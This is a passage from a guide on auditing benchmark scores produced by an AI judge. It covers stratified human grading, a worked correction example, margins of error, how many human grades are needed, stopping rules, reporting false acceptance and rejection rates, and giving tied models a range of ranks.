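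4. For each candidate, average the corrections within each group, weight each average by the group's share of all the questions, and add the total to the judge's score.

A program or a model can do the sorting in step 1, because sorting mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that when groups are based on a model's confidence, random sampling within each group and correct weighting make the estimate valid, even if the confidence signal is poor.

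Suppose the judge agrees with the key on 800 of 1,000 questions and gives a candidate 64%. In the sample from those 800, it wrongly accepts two answers and wrongly rejects one, so the average correction is −1 point. In the sample from the other 200, it wrongly accepts 20 and wrongly rejects two, so the average correction is −18 points. The corrected score is 64 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 18 = 59.6%.

The margin of error for the score that people would have given all 1,000 answers is then about 2.8 points either way. It would be 3.2 points if the evaluator had drawn the 200 questions without grouping them, and 6.1 points using the human grades alone. Grouping narrows the margin only a little. Its main benefit is supplying 100 human grades, instead of about 40, on the questions where the judge needs the key. If 65 of those 100 answers were wrong, the judge accepted 20 of the 65, or 31%. The true rate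 could be anywhere from about 21% to 43%, but that range is narrow enough to show whether the judge is accepting shared mistakes.

#### Adjusting the numbers

Two candidates audited this way need to be roughly four points apart before the audit can separate them. To separate closer ones, the evaluator needs more human grades. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a way to calculate how many, and recommends collecting more of them for groups of answers where the judge predicts people's grades poorly. A pilot of 25 questions per group is usually enough to identify those groups.

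Ten candidates would require 2,000 grades. If that is too many, the evaluator can audit the candidates whose order matters most, plus any related to the judge, and give only a range for the rest. A second AI judge is a poor replacement for the human graders, since it may share the first one's errors. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when they ignored shared errors.

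The evaluator should decide on the number of grades before starting, because ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for checking the result after each batch and stopping once one model is clearly ahead. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed a 95% interval after every answer in a simulation, the interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. They also describe intervals that stay valid under repeated checking but are wider.

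### What to publish with the score

A reader can't redo the correction from a single corrected figure, so the evaluator should publish, for each candidate:

- the judge's raw score and the corrected score, with a confidence interval and a note on whether it covers only these questions or others like them;
- the false acceptance and false rejection rates, with the counts behind them, separately for questions where the judge's belief agreed and disagreed with the reference;
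- the number of human grades and how the evaluator chose the answers to be graded;
- the judge's exact version, its prompt and the version of the key.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows why raw figures are useful. The researchers had GPT-5.4 decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and published both the raw and corrected results. The judge's false rejection rate was 12.9% and its false acceptance rate was 3.2%. At those rates, the formula leaves a raw figure of 20% almost unchanged but reduces a raw 5% to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches would be false acceptances. A reader who doubts the 3.2% can substitute another value and see how much the result changes.

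If the audit can't separate some of the models, a ranking should give each model a range of places. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. If one of five models is clearly ahead and the audit can't separate the other four, the leader is ranked first and each of the others is ranked "second to fifth".
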